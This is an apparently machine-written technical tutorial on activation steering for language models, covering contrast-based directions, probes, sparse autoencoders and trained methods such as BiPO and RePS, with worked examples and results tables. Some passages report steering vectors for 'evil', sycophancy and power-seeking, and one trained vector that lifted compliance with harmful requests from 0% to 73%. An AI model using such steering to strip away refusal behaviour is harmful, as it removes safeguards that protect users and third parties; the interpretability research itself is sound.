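# Interpretable sliders for language models: training activation directions and testing what they change

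## What a slider is and what it does inside the model

A slider for a language model is a labelled control that makes the model's text show more or less of one concept, such as formality or extraversion. Moving it changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from the prompt to predict the next word, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. As the model runs, software multiplies a fixed vector by a strength that the user sets and adds the result to the activations. Many researchers call the vector a steering vector and the technique activation steering.

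Sliders are appealing because people often want more or less of a quality, and it is hard to say how much in words. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) note in *DimSteer* that writers may recognise the style they want only once they see it on the screen. The usual alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which trains the weights further on examples of the wanted style. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that covering every combination of N traits, each high or low, would take 2^N separately trained models. Five personality traits would need 32 models, whereas five sliders could do the same job if each one works and moving one doesn't spoil the effect of another.

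### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a tokenizer turns the word "cat" into the number 1777, and a lookup table turns 1777 into a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then updates that list. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the process again.

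The way the layers are connected matters a good deal for sliders. For each token there is one running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, explain that every layer reads from this stream, computes something and adds its result back. At any height in the stack the stream is therefore a plain sum: the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. Whatever a layer has written stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. (There are hints that some components do remove things, which could cancel part of an added vector.)

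The residual stream has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and tens of thousands in some large models, and no single number has to correspond to a concept. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So researchers tend to look for concepts as directions in the stream, which may involve every number in it.

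### Adding a direction

A slider does to the residual stream what a layer does: it adds a vector. Write h for the stream at one token and one chosen layer, v for the direction and α for the strength. Then

h' = h + αv

and the rest of the model runs as usual on h'.

Suppose the stream had only three numbers, with h = (2, 1, 0) and v = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The direction v has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. At a strength of α = 5, the slider adds (0, 3, 4), so h' = (2, 4, 4). The reading along v measures how much of the concept is present, and is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. It rises from 0.6 to 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.6. The increase always equals α when v has length 1. A strength of −5 would have lowered the reading to −4.4.

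Moving the slider doesn't change the reading along any direction at right angles to v. The reading along (1, 0, 0), for example, stays at 2. But if (0, 1, 0) stood for a second concept, the slider would also raise that concept's reading from 1 to 4, because (0, 1, 0) partly overlaps with v. Braun calls such concepts entangled and cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

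We can calculate the change exactly only at the layer where the vector is added. Later layers are non-linear, so doubling α doubles the added vector but does not necessarily double the effect on the text. It may change nothing visible, or it may make the sentence incoherent. The effect also depends on which layer and token positions receive the vector, which the equation does not specify. Some methods add it at every position, but Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added theirs at only some positions in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

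In one experiment, they built a "weddings" vector for GPT-2-XL and tried it at each layer. It worked at the first layer, and its effect grew up to layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90% of the steered completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the vector. In a separate check on ordinary web text, the tokens whose probability rose most were mostly wedding words, while those whose probability fell had no obvious theme.

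### Are concepts directions?

A slider is useful only if a concept such as formality or honesty corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The idea that such concepts do is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives a testable version, in which a property has a single direction and the reading along it rises steadily as the property becomes more present in the text.

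Braun distinguishes two versions of the idea that models represent concepts as directions. In the weak version, this is approximately true of some concepts, and in the strong version it is true of all or nearly all. The weak version has decent support. Researchers have repeatedly used simple classifiers to find single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and pushing activations along those directions changes the matching behaviour. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false. Some small networks have "onion-like" axes, along which a larger distance means a different kind of thing rather than more of the same thing. A slider would fail on such an axis, because turning it up would change what it controls. Models also represent days of the week and months as circles, which take two dimensions, so a single direction cannot capture them.

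Each time researchers train a slider, they assume that the hypothesis holds for that slider's concept, and the slider tests that assumption. A formality slider that works is evidence that the hypothesis holds for formality, but rather weak evidence that it holds for honesty.

The toy example used the same v for adding and for reading, but these are different operations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that "adding this vector produces the concept" and "this reading detects the concept" are separate claims about separate mathematical objects. Suppose the third axis of the same three-number space is measured in units half as large, so every value on it doubles. The vector to add becomes (0, 0.6, 1.6), but the weights for the reading must become (0, 0.6, 0.4) so that the steered state, now written (2, 4, 8), still reads 5.6. The vector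 and the weights now contain different numbers, although the model hasn't changed.

Relating the direction that detects a concept to the one that steers towards it requires a further assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in the activation space. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a 2023 proposal for such a measure, the "causal inner product", which is meant to let detection and steering share one geometry. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024), von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues found that the classifiers that detected a concept best did not always supply the best directions for steering towards it.

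### The parts of a slider

A complete slider has a direction, a layer at which to add it, an adjustable strength, a working range and a label. The working range is the interval of strengths over which the intended behaviour changes and the text stays coherent.

Mallavarapu and Gu's writing tool, DimSteer, has most of these parts. For each prompt, it samples several completions from the model Qwen3.5-4B, records the activations at layer 21 and finds the axes along which the completions differ most. A second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gives each axis a short name and identifies which end is which. The user sees the name, a slider centred on zero and a snippet of text from each end, and drags the slider to set the strength. Other methods start from a concept the researcher has chosen and compute the direction from contrasting examples, either by subtracting average activations or by training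 a simple classifier.

A slider's direction, layer and strength determine what the model computes. Its label is a claim about how that computation affects the text, and the claim can be false even when the slider runs correctly. Mallavarapu and Gu therefore treat their controls as "interface hypotheses", which users can inspect, ignore or reset.

### Where the idea came from

The first steering vectors were meant to make a frozen model produce one exact sentence, not to represent a concept. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, traces them to 2019 work on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, then did the same with the smallest GPT-2. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the target sentence as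 probable as possible. When they added the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced its targets almost perfectly. The method failed when they added it at the embedding or just before the output.

The same paper contains something much closer to a slider. The team averaged the vectors of 100 positive review sentences and of 100 negative ones, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference to a sentence's own vector at various strengths. A complaint about bland desserts came out unchanged at 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 it became a statement that the desserts were tasty. In the opposite direction, a sentence praising the taste was also unchanged at the first two strengths, then turned into repetitive text about bitterness at 1.5 and a fluent complaint at 2.0. So a handful of examples in 2022 already showed a range of strengths with no effect, a breakdown in the text, and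 a difference between the two directions.

Turner and colleagues dropped the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, needs only one pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer and subtracts the second set from the first. It then scales the difference and adds it to the model's activations while the model processes the user's prompt. As methods like this spread, the term "steering vector" came to mean a vector for a concept rather than a vector for a sentence.

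The word "slider" comes to this topic from image generation. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained sliders for diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step. These sliders change the model's weights, not its activations, using the formula W = W₀ + αΔW, where W₀ holds the original weights and ΔW is a small trained change, built as the product of two thin matrices to keep it simple. Each slider has a positive and a negative pole, such as old and young. Training pushes the model's pictures of a person towards the first and away from the second, and the user can then vary α freely without retraining. Training on a single pair of prompts sometimes changed other attributes too, so the team repeated the contrast across a set of "preservation concepts". For an age slider, for instance, they named different races in the prompts so that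 age would change and race would not.

### Scoring a slider, and what to ask of it

Three measuring devices come up in nearly every test of a text slider.

A judge is a separate language model that scores outputs against a written rubric. Hoppe and colleagues had their steered model respond in free text to questionnaire statements such as "I am the life of the party", and GPT-4 rated the trait in each response from 1 to 5. They avoided asking the steered model to rate itself because such self-reports are often unreliable.

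Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so if the model gives every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8. A sharp rise often means the text is broken, and Hoppe and colleagues discard any slider strength that raises perplexity by more than 50%. This check can miss text that repeats itself in a loop, because such text can be very predictable.

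The prompting baseline is a written request for the same change, with no edit to the activations. A slider that works less well than a prompt may still be scientifically interesting, but it is hard to recommend as a tool. When Turner and colleagues tried to make OPT, an open model from 2022, less toxic, steering lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while prompting raised it to 0.200. OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so this result is weak evidence that steering would beat prompting on current chat models, which are.

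*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a good slider for images, video or audio should cover a wide range, change the output in smooth steps, and preserve everything else. The paper also reports that equal steps in strength often produce unequal steps in the result, and that it is unclear at what strength a concept saturates. For text, it makes sense to define these properties in a little more detail and add two more.

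- The response rises steadily with the strength. Hoppe and colleagues report this for three personality traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though their plot leaves out the settings that broke the perplexity limit.
- Both ends work. A formality slider should also be able to make text more casual. In the GPT-2 experiments, turning negative sentences positive gave more fluent and accurate results than the reverse.
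- It holds across inputs. A good average can hide a lot: Braun notes that the effect on individual inputs is often negligible and sometimes runs backwards.
- Other behaviours stay put. This can't always hold completely, because some concepts overlap in the world as well as in the model. Toxic text is usually negative text, so a sentiment slider will probably move toxicity too.
- The label is true. von Rütte and colleagues tried to steer models towards "appropriateness", meaning that the model helps with harmless requests and refuses toxic ones, and found that the concept got mixed up with plain compliance. A control labelled "formal" that really just lengthens sentences could meet the other four demands and still fail this one.

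## Finding a direction from contrasting examples

The simplest way to find a direction for a slider is to compare texts that show the concept with texts that don't. A researcher runs the model on both groups, records the activations at one layer, and computes a vector that points from the second group towards the first. This takes little work because nobody has to adjust the vector based on what the steered model writes. However, the vector reflects every difference between the two groups, and they rarely differ only in the concept.

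### Choosing the contrast

The smallest dataset is a single contrast pair, such as the "Love" and "Hate" that Turner and colleagues used. The resulting direction includes any peculiarities of those two words. Averaging over many pairs removes the peculiarities that vary from pair to pair, but not those that recur. For example, if every formal email is longer than its casual version, adding more pairs only gives a more precise estimate of a direction that combines formality and length.

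One way to keep the two texts alike is to make them differ by a single token. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, contrastive activation addition, in which both texts are the same multiple-choice question and only the answer letter at the end changes. One letter picks the answer that shows the behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other picks the answer that doesn't. Topic and length cancel because the question is the same in both texts. The effect of the letter itself cancels only if the sycophantic answer is "A" about as often as "B". The direction also comes from a model choosing an option, which is a different task from writing a paragraph.

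A design that takes less work uses an instruction to create the contrast. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, start from 400 general statements such as "Money can't buy happiness" and ask the model what it thinks of each. They put a sentence like "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." before half of these prompts. A dataset for a new concept then needs only one new sentence. But the added sentence also shifts the position of every token after it, and it often asks the model to play a part, so the direction can pick up position and role-play as well as the concept. The instruction also affects some prompts more than others. In the paper's example, telling a model to be afraid of snakes will change its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than its answer to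 "What color is the sky?"

Other researchers use finished texts from both ends of a scale. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) built directions for the Big Five personality traits from 5,000 texts high in each trait and 5,000 low in it. Finished texts are closer to what a slider should produce, but they are the hardest to match on everything except the trait. An extraverted reply probably has more exclamation marks than an introverted one, and may well cover different topics.

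Finally, each text has many tokens, and the researcher has to choose which token's activation to record. Most researchers use the last or second-to-last token, because attention can bring in information from the whole text by that point. This choice matters more than the choice of formula.

### Three ways to compute the direction

The **difference of means** averages the recorded activations in each group and subtracts:

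v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average over texts with the concept and μ₀ the average over texts without it. Researchers usually then divide v by its length. The method needs two groups of texts and has no settings to tune. Bhandari and colleagues put the activations on a common scale, compute this vector at every layer, and then combine the layers, giving more weight to those that best separate high from low.

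**Principal component analysis** works on the differences within pairs, dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and looks for the direction along which they are largest. It picks the v of length 1 that maximises

Σᵢ (v · dᵢ)²

A direction and its opposite score the same here, so the researcher has to choose the sign afterwards, usually by checking that readings along v increase with the labels. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Representation Engineering* for concepts such as honesty and power-seeking.

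A **linear probe** is a classifier. In its logistic form, it estimates the probability that a text has the concept as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The direction is w divided by its length. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes w geometrically, as the vector at right angles to the boundary between the two classes. Linear regression is similar, except that it fits the labels 0 and 1 with a straight-line prediction. Without any penalty on large weights, it gives the same direction as a classical formula, linear discriminant analysis:

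v ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

In this formula Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much each coordinate varies among texts in the same group and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the difference of means along noisy coordinates. A few hundred texts are too few to estimate a covariance over thousands of coordinates reliably, so in practice researchers add a penalty on large weights. As the penalty grows, the regression direction moves back towards the plain difference of means.

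### A worked case of contamination

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, the first for the concept and the second for the length of the text. The texts with the concept happen to be longer, so the class means differ by (2, 2). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated. A perfect slider would add (1, 0).

The difference of means is (2, 2), so it adds one unit of length for every unit of concept. The covariance-corrected direction divides each entry by its variance, which gives (2/1, 2/4) = (2, 0.5), so it adds only a quarter of a unit of length for every unit of concept.

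Principal component analysis does worse than either. If the researcher pairs the texts at random, each difference contains the noise of two texts, so the variances double to 2 and 8. Averaging the products of the entries of dᵢ gives the matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 12). Its main eigenvector is (1, 2), because multiplying the matrix by (1, 2) gives (14, 28). The direction tilts towards length because length varies a lot. Better-matched pairs would reduce this tilt, since whatever the two texts share cancels in the difference.

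If the noise follows a bell curve, we can also calculate how often each direction would classify a text correctly when used as a detector with the best cut-off.

| Direction | Vector, scaled | Length added per unit of concept | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (1, 2) | 2 | 77% |
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 1 | 81% |
| Covariance-corrected | (1, 0.25) | 0.25 | 87% |
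| Concept alone | (1, 0) | 0 | 84% |

The covariance correction shrinks whatever is noisy, whether or not it is relevant, so it does not remove contamination in general. If text length had varied little within each class, with a variance of 0.25, the corrected direction would have been (2, 8), which is mostly length. A fixed instruction sentence comes close to this situation because it shifts every prompt in one group by the same number of tokens. The dependable fix is to match the lengths in the data. The means then differ by (2, 0), and with enough texts all three formulas give a direction with no length in it. For the principal component, the concept gap must also be large enough to outweigh the noise.

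### Why a better detector need not be a better lever

The most accurate detector in the table still has a length component because length helps tell the classes apart in that dataset. A slider that uses the same direction adds this unwanted component along with the intended trait.

Probes can also put weight on coordinates that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the concept changes only the first of two coordinates, so the means differ by (2, 0), and the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The covariance-corrected direction is then proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first, which raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. But a slider built from this probe would also push the second coordinate down, even though the concept doesn't change it. The difference of means, (2, 0), detects the concept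 less accurately but is the right direction for a slider, because it matches the change the concept makes.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) tested detectors of hallucinated answers on Llama-3.1-8B. At each method's best single layer, accuracy was 92.0% for linear regression, 92.8% for logistic regression and 77.3% for the method based on principal components. When Davarmanesh and colleagues later used such directions to steer the same model, principal components scored 73.8% and linear regression 50.8%. The reversal is large, but the two experiments involved different concepts, so their results aren't directly comparable.

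The detection results also hint that probes owe part of their accuracy to cues peculiar to the texts they were trained on. When Beaglehole and colleagues used directions learned on question answering to detect hallucinations in general, principal components (80.1%) did slightly better than linear regression (78.6%) and much better than logistic regression (71.0%). One dataset alone would not be enough to establish this explanation.

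### Starting from a description of the trait

Writing good contrasting examples by hand takes work. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates it with a pipeline that needs only the name of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and a short description.

1. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), a set of questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric.
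2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of system prompt.
3. A judge scores every answer, and the researchers discard answers that don't match their instructions, such as a kind answer given under an "evil" prompt.
4. They average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, and take the difference of means at each layer.

The instruction design counts a prompt as an example of the concept even if the instruction had no effect, and the filtering addresses this weakness. Averaging activations over the answer also ties the direction to text the model writes, whereas activations from a single token at the end of the prompt may reflect only the request.

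Adding the vectors to two open chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, made evil, sycophantic and hallucinated answers more common. Subtracting them from models that had acquired these traits in fine-tuning reduced the traits, but strong subtraction also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Adding the vectors during fine-tuning, which reduced the training pressure to shift the weights in those directions, limited the traits with less damage to MMLU scores.

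The direction depends heavily on the description. If the model that writes the prompts portrays evil as theatrical, the direction will probably include some theatricality, and a judge that also treats theatricality as a sign of evil won't filter it out.

### Recursive Feature Machines

With a linear probe, moving a given distance along one direction raises the concept's score by the same amount wherever the activation starts. The Recursive Feature Machine, which Beaglehole and colleagues apply to language models, removes this restriction but still summarises the result as a direction.

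It begins with a nonlinear predictor f, which scores a new activation by comparing it with the training examples and giving nearby ones more influence. At each example, the algorithm computes the gradient ∇f, the direction in which the score rises fastest from that point. It then averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The matrix M is large along directions that strongly affect the prediction. The algorithm uses M to redefine distance so that differences along those directions count for more. It then refits f and repeats. The slider's direction is the main eigenvector of the last M. If f were linear, every gradient would equal w and the method would return an ordinary probe.

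Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, and the prompts need not come in pairs. The algorithm does not separate the concept from other things that predict the label, so a confound in the prompts can affect the direction it finds, just as it can affect a probe.

The version published in *Science* in 2026 covered 512 concepts. The MIT News article *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists their five classes: fears (including one of buttons), experts, moods, fondness for particular places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. In one demonstration, the team strengthened a "conspiracy theorist" direction in a model and asked it about the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth. The model answered in a conspiracy theorist's tone.

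Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same 512 concepts to compare five methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They varied the token at which they recorded activations, trying the four that end every prompt: a marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. They also tried choosing the token separately at each layer, using the one with the highest attention to the instruction sentence. The scores are percentages.

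| Method | Header opens | "assistant" | Header closes | Line break | Picked by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Feature Machine | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 78.2 |
| Difference of means | 49.4 | 24.3 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 74.4 |
| Principal component | 49.1 | 24.2 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression | 55.1 | 26.8 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 69.7 |
| Linear regression | 34.2 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 34.6 | 50.8 |

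The Recursive Feature Machine comes first in three of the five columns, but with tokens picked by attention it beats the difference of means by less than four points. Changing the token changes either method's score by about fifty points. For fears, the Recursive Feature Machine scored 10.3% with the original choice, the marker that closes the header, and 74.5% with the marker two tokens earlier. A researcher who had tried only the original marker could easily have concluded that models have no usable direction for fear of marriage. For moods, the same change lowered the score from 99.0% to 72.5%.

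These scores are generous. GPT-4o judged the answers to five questions per concept, and a question counted as a success if *any* of several strengths worked. A person using a slider doesn't get to pick a new strength for each question after seeing the answers. Radhakrishnan worked on both the original method and the comparison, so an independent replication would be useful.

The same team then replaced the yes-or-no labels with graded ones. Each prompt's label was the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, so prompts on which the instruction had little effect counted for less. This raised the Recursive Feature Machine from 78.2% to 94.8% and linear regression from 50.8% to 83.5%. But on Llama-3.1-70B, graded labels lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%, and they did slightly better only with three times as much data.

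### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to skip the contrast altogether. Its training rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a dictionary direction, aⱼ is how strongly it is present, and most of the aⱼ are zero. To make a slider, a researcher finds a dictionary direction that is active on texts about the concept and uses it as v. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge direction. When Anthropic strengthened it in its model Claude, the bridge dominated Claude's answers. *Eiffel Tower Llama*, a write-up of a similar project, calls this approach more principled than subtracting averages, though researchers dispute how well it steers in practice.

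This method needs no labelled texts for the concept, but it needs an autoencoder already trained on that model and layer, and somebody has to choose the entry. An entry's name is usually based on the text that activates it, which is evidence of what the entry detects. One concept may also be spread over several entries, or one entry may combine the concept with something that often appears beside it.

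An autoencoder can also remove noise from a direction computed from contrasts. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) run the activations of both groups through the autoencoder and keep only the k entries whose average activity differs most between the groups. They rebuild the activations from those entries, add back the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and then compute a difference of means or train a probe as usual.

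They tested this on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts each, and measured how many more answers showed the behaviour after steering. For the difference of means, the best value of k improved five of the six. The figure for sycophancy rose from 16% to 26%, while the figure for refusal fell from 34% to 32%. But choosing the best of four values separately for each behaviour overstates the benefit. With k fixed at 1,000, the average over the six rises only from about 20% to 23%, and for probes the average falls at every value of k they tried. Since each prompt accounts for two percentage points, most of these differences could be due to chance.

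The procedure keeps the entries that differ most between the groups, so if the formal texts are all longer, an entry for length is likely to remain after the cleaning. More prompts wouldn't fix this. *Making linear probes interpretable*, a forum post, suggests a variant that would at least expose the problem. It trains a probe on the autoencoder's entries with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, then builds the direction as Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ from the few entries that remain. A researcher can read that short list, find the entry for length, and delete it before building the slider.

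## Training a direction so that both ends of the slider work

Researchers can train a direction by adding the current vector to the model's activations, measuring how probable the wanted text becomes, adjusting the vector to make that text more probable, and repeating. Unlike the formulas for computing a direction, training accounts for what the model writes once a slider adds the vector. Subramani and colleagues trained vectors for single sentences in 2022, and later methods train them for concepts.

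### The language-modelling loss

Suppose each training example is a prompt x with a reply y that expresses the concept. The plainest loss is the one that language models themselves train on:

L(v) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁; h + αv)

At each position, the model receives the prompt and the correct reply so far, and the loss is small if the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Software then computes the gradient g, which measures how the loss would change if the residual stream at the chosen layer changed slightly. The gradient for v is αg, summed over the tokens that receive the vector. Each training step moves v slightly against this gradient and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

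This loss includes only the positive strength. Suppose direction A changes the log-probability of a formal reply by 10α, and direction B changes it by 10α². At α = 1, both raise it by 10, so they have the same loss. At α = −1, A lowers it by 10 but B still raises it, so a slider built from B would make text more formal at both ends. For very small strengths, reversing the sign roughly reverses the effect, but a slider's working strengths aren't always that small. Even if the negative end makes formal replies less probable, the loss doesn't constrain whether casual prose or gibberish replaces them.

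### One vector for detecting and steering

ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the steering benchmark AxBench, trains one vector to do two jobs. It first takes a reading at every token, aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · v), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then averages the k largest readings in the text and uses that average, ā, as the strength during training. The joint loss is

L(v) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; h + āv) + λ Σ aᵢ

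where the last sum covers every token outside the top k. The first term trains v to steer. The second pushes most readings towards zero, so that v responds to a few tokens and not to everything, and λ sets how much this matters. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, point out that this ties the steering to activations that already express the concept, and that the method is otherwise close to plain language-modelling training.

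Using the same v to detect a concept and to steer the model assumes that the best direction for detection is also good for steering, which is often false. Because ā is never negative, ReFT-r1 doesn't train the negative end of the slider either.

### BiPO: reversing the sign and the preference together

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, started from a failure of contrastive activation addition, which computes a direction from the activations at multiple-choice answer letters. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat whether to keep some buried gold secret, appended the letter for "yes", and added the computed wealth-seeking vector. The model then advised honesty, so the activation at the letter poorly predicted what the model would write.

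Their method, bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), compares whole replies. Each example has a question q, a reply r_T that shows the target behaviour and a reply r_O that shows the opposite. The loss is

L(v) = −E[ log σ( dβ log (π(r_T | A(q) + dv) / π(r_T | A(q))) − dβ log (π(r_O | A(q) + dv) / π(r_O | A(q))) ) ]

A(q) is the activations at the chosen layer, and π is the probability that the rest of the model assigns to a reply. Each logarithm therefore measures how much the vector has raised the log-probability of one reply compared with the unsteered model. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β, typically 0.1, sets how quickly the loss levels off as the difference grows. The sign d is +1 or −1, drawn at random for each batch, and E is the average over signs and examples.

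Training adds v and favours the target reply when d = +1, and subtracts v and favours the opposite reply when d = −1. Using both signs gives directions A and B different losses. If we assume for simplicity that neither direction affects the opposite reply, then with β = 0.1, direction A has a loss of 0.31 at both signs, while direction B has a loss of 0.31 at +1 and 1.31 at −1. Direction B's average loss is therefore 0.81, which is worse than the 0.69 for adding no vector at all.

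Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from Llama-2-7b-chat on a scale of 1 to 4. Power-seeking scores were 1.20 at a strength of −1, 1.67 at 0 and 2.38 at +1, and wealth-seeking scores were 1.25, 1.46 and 1.89. Scores changed less in the negative direction, perhaps because the unsteered scores were already near the minimum. Tests on harmful requests give the clearest evidence that both ends work. Adding a trained vector raised the share of these requests that the model answered from 0% to 73%, whereas vectors computed by two other methods left it at 0%. Subtracting the trained vector cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 16% to 0%.

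These tests used models with about 7 billion parameters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) later applied BiPO to the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The two poles were replies that seek a relationship with the user and replies that avoid one.

### What RePS changed

BiPO does much worse when the model would hardly ever write the wanted text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that the comparison with the unsteered model causes this, and the formula shows how it could. Suppose the unsteered model gives an ordinary reply a log-probability of −40 and a reply full of gambling metaphors −140. If a vector closes half of that gap, the number inside σ is 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the loss is only 0.007. Training nearly stops, although the gambling reply's log-probability is still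 50 below the ordinary reply's.

Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the comparison. Write yᶜ for the reply with the concept, y for the ordinary reply and |y| for its number of tokens. Leaving out a constant bias that the method also trains, the loss is

L(v) = −E[ log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻) ]

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x; h + fv) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x; h + fv)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p(y | x; h⁰) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x; h⁰)

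with the weights

β⁺ = max(log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x), 1)

β⁻ = max(log p(yᶜ | x) − log p(y | x), 1)

Δ⁺ trains the positive end of the slider. It grows as steering makes the concept reply more probable and the ordinary reply less probable. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long replies from dominating. The weight β⁺ is large when the unsteered model finds the concept reply unlikely. In the gambling example it is 100, so training keeps raising that reply's probability long after BiPO would have levelled off. The strength f is drawn at random from 2 to 20 for the Gemma-2 models and from 20 to 200 for Gemma-3, so the vector has to work over a range of strengths.

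Δ⁻ trains the other end, with the preference reversed. But RePS doesn't subtract a multiple of v here. It removes whatever positive amount of v is already present:

h⁰ = h − (ReLU(h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

If h = (2, 1, 0) and v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the reading is 0.6. Removing it gives h⁰ = (2, 0.64, −0.48), whose reading along v is zero. If the reading were negative, the removal would leave h unchanged.

BiPO trains the negative end of the slider to produce the opposite behaviour, and RePS trains it to produce text without the concept. These are much the same for gambling but not for formality, because text without formality could be neutral, and a user who drags the slider left probably expects casual text.

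### Results from 2B to 27B

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on Gemma, Google's family of open models. For each concept, they trained on 72 pairs of replies, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies that contained the concept. The concepts were mostly irrelevant to the prompts. For example, a request for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* was paired with the concept of online gambling. AxBench combines judge scores for concept, relevance and fluency into a number from 0 to 2.

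The suppression test measured whether negative slider strengths kept the concept out of the model's output when the prompt asked for it. All the trained methods in the table add a single vector at one layer.

| Task | Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Add | Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
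| Add | ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | – | – |
| Add | BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Add | Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Add | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Suppress | Prompt | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Suppress | Language modelling | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
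| Suppress | RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

RePS beats the language-modelling loss at adding concepts in all six columns, but by only 0.011 at 12B and 0.041 at 27B, and the best scores of repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.05. Prompting scores highest in every column except layer 10 of the 2B model. The 12B and 27B columns aren't comparable with the rest, because those models wrote longer replies and had improved training data.

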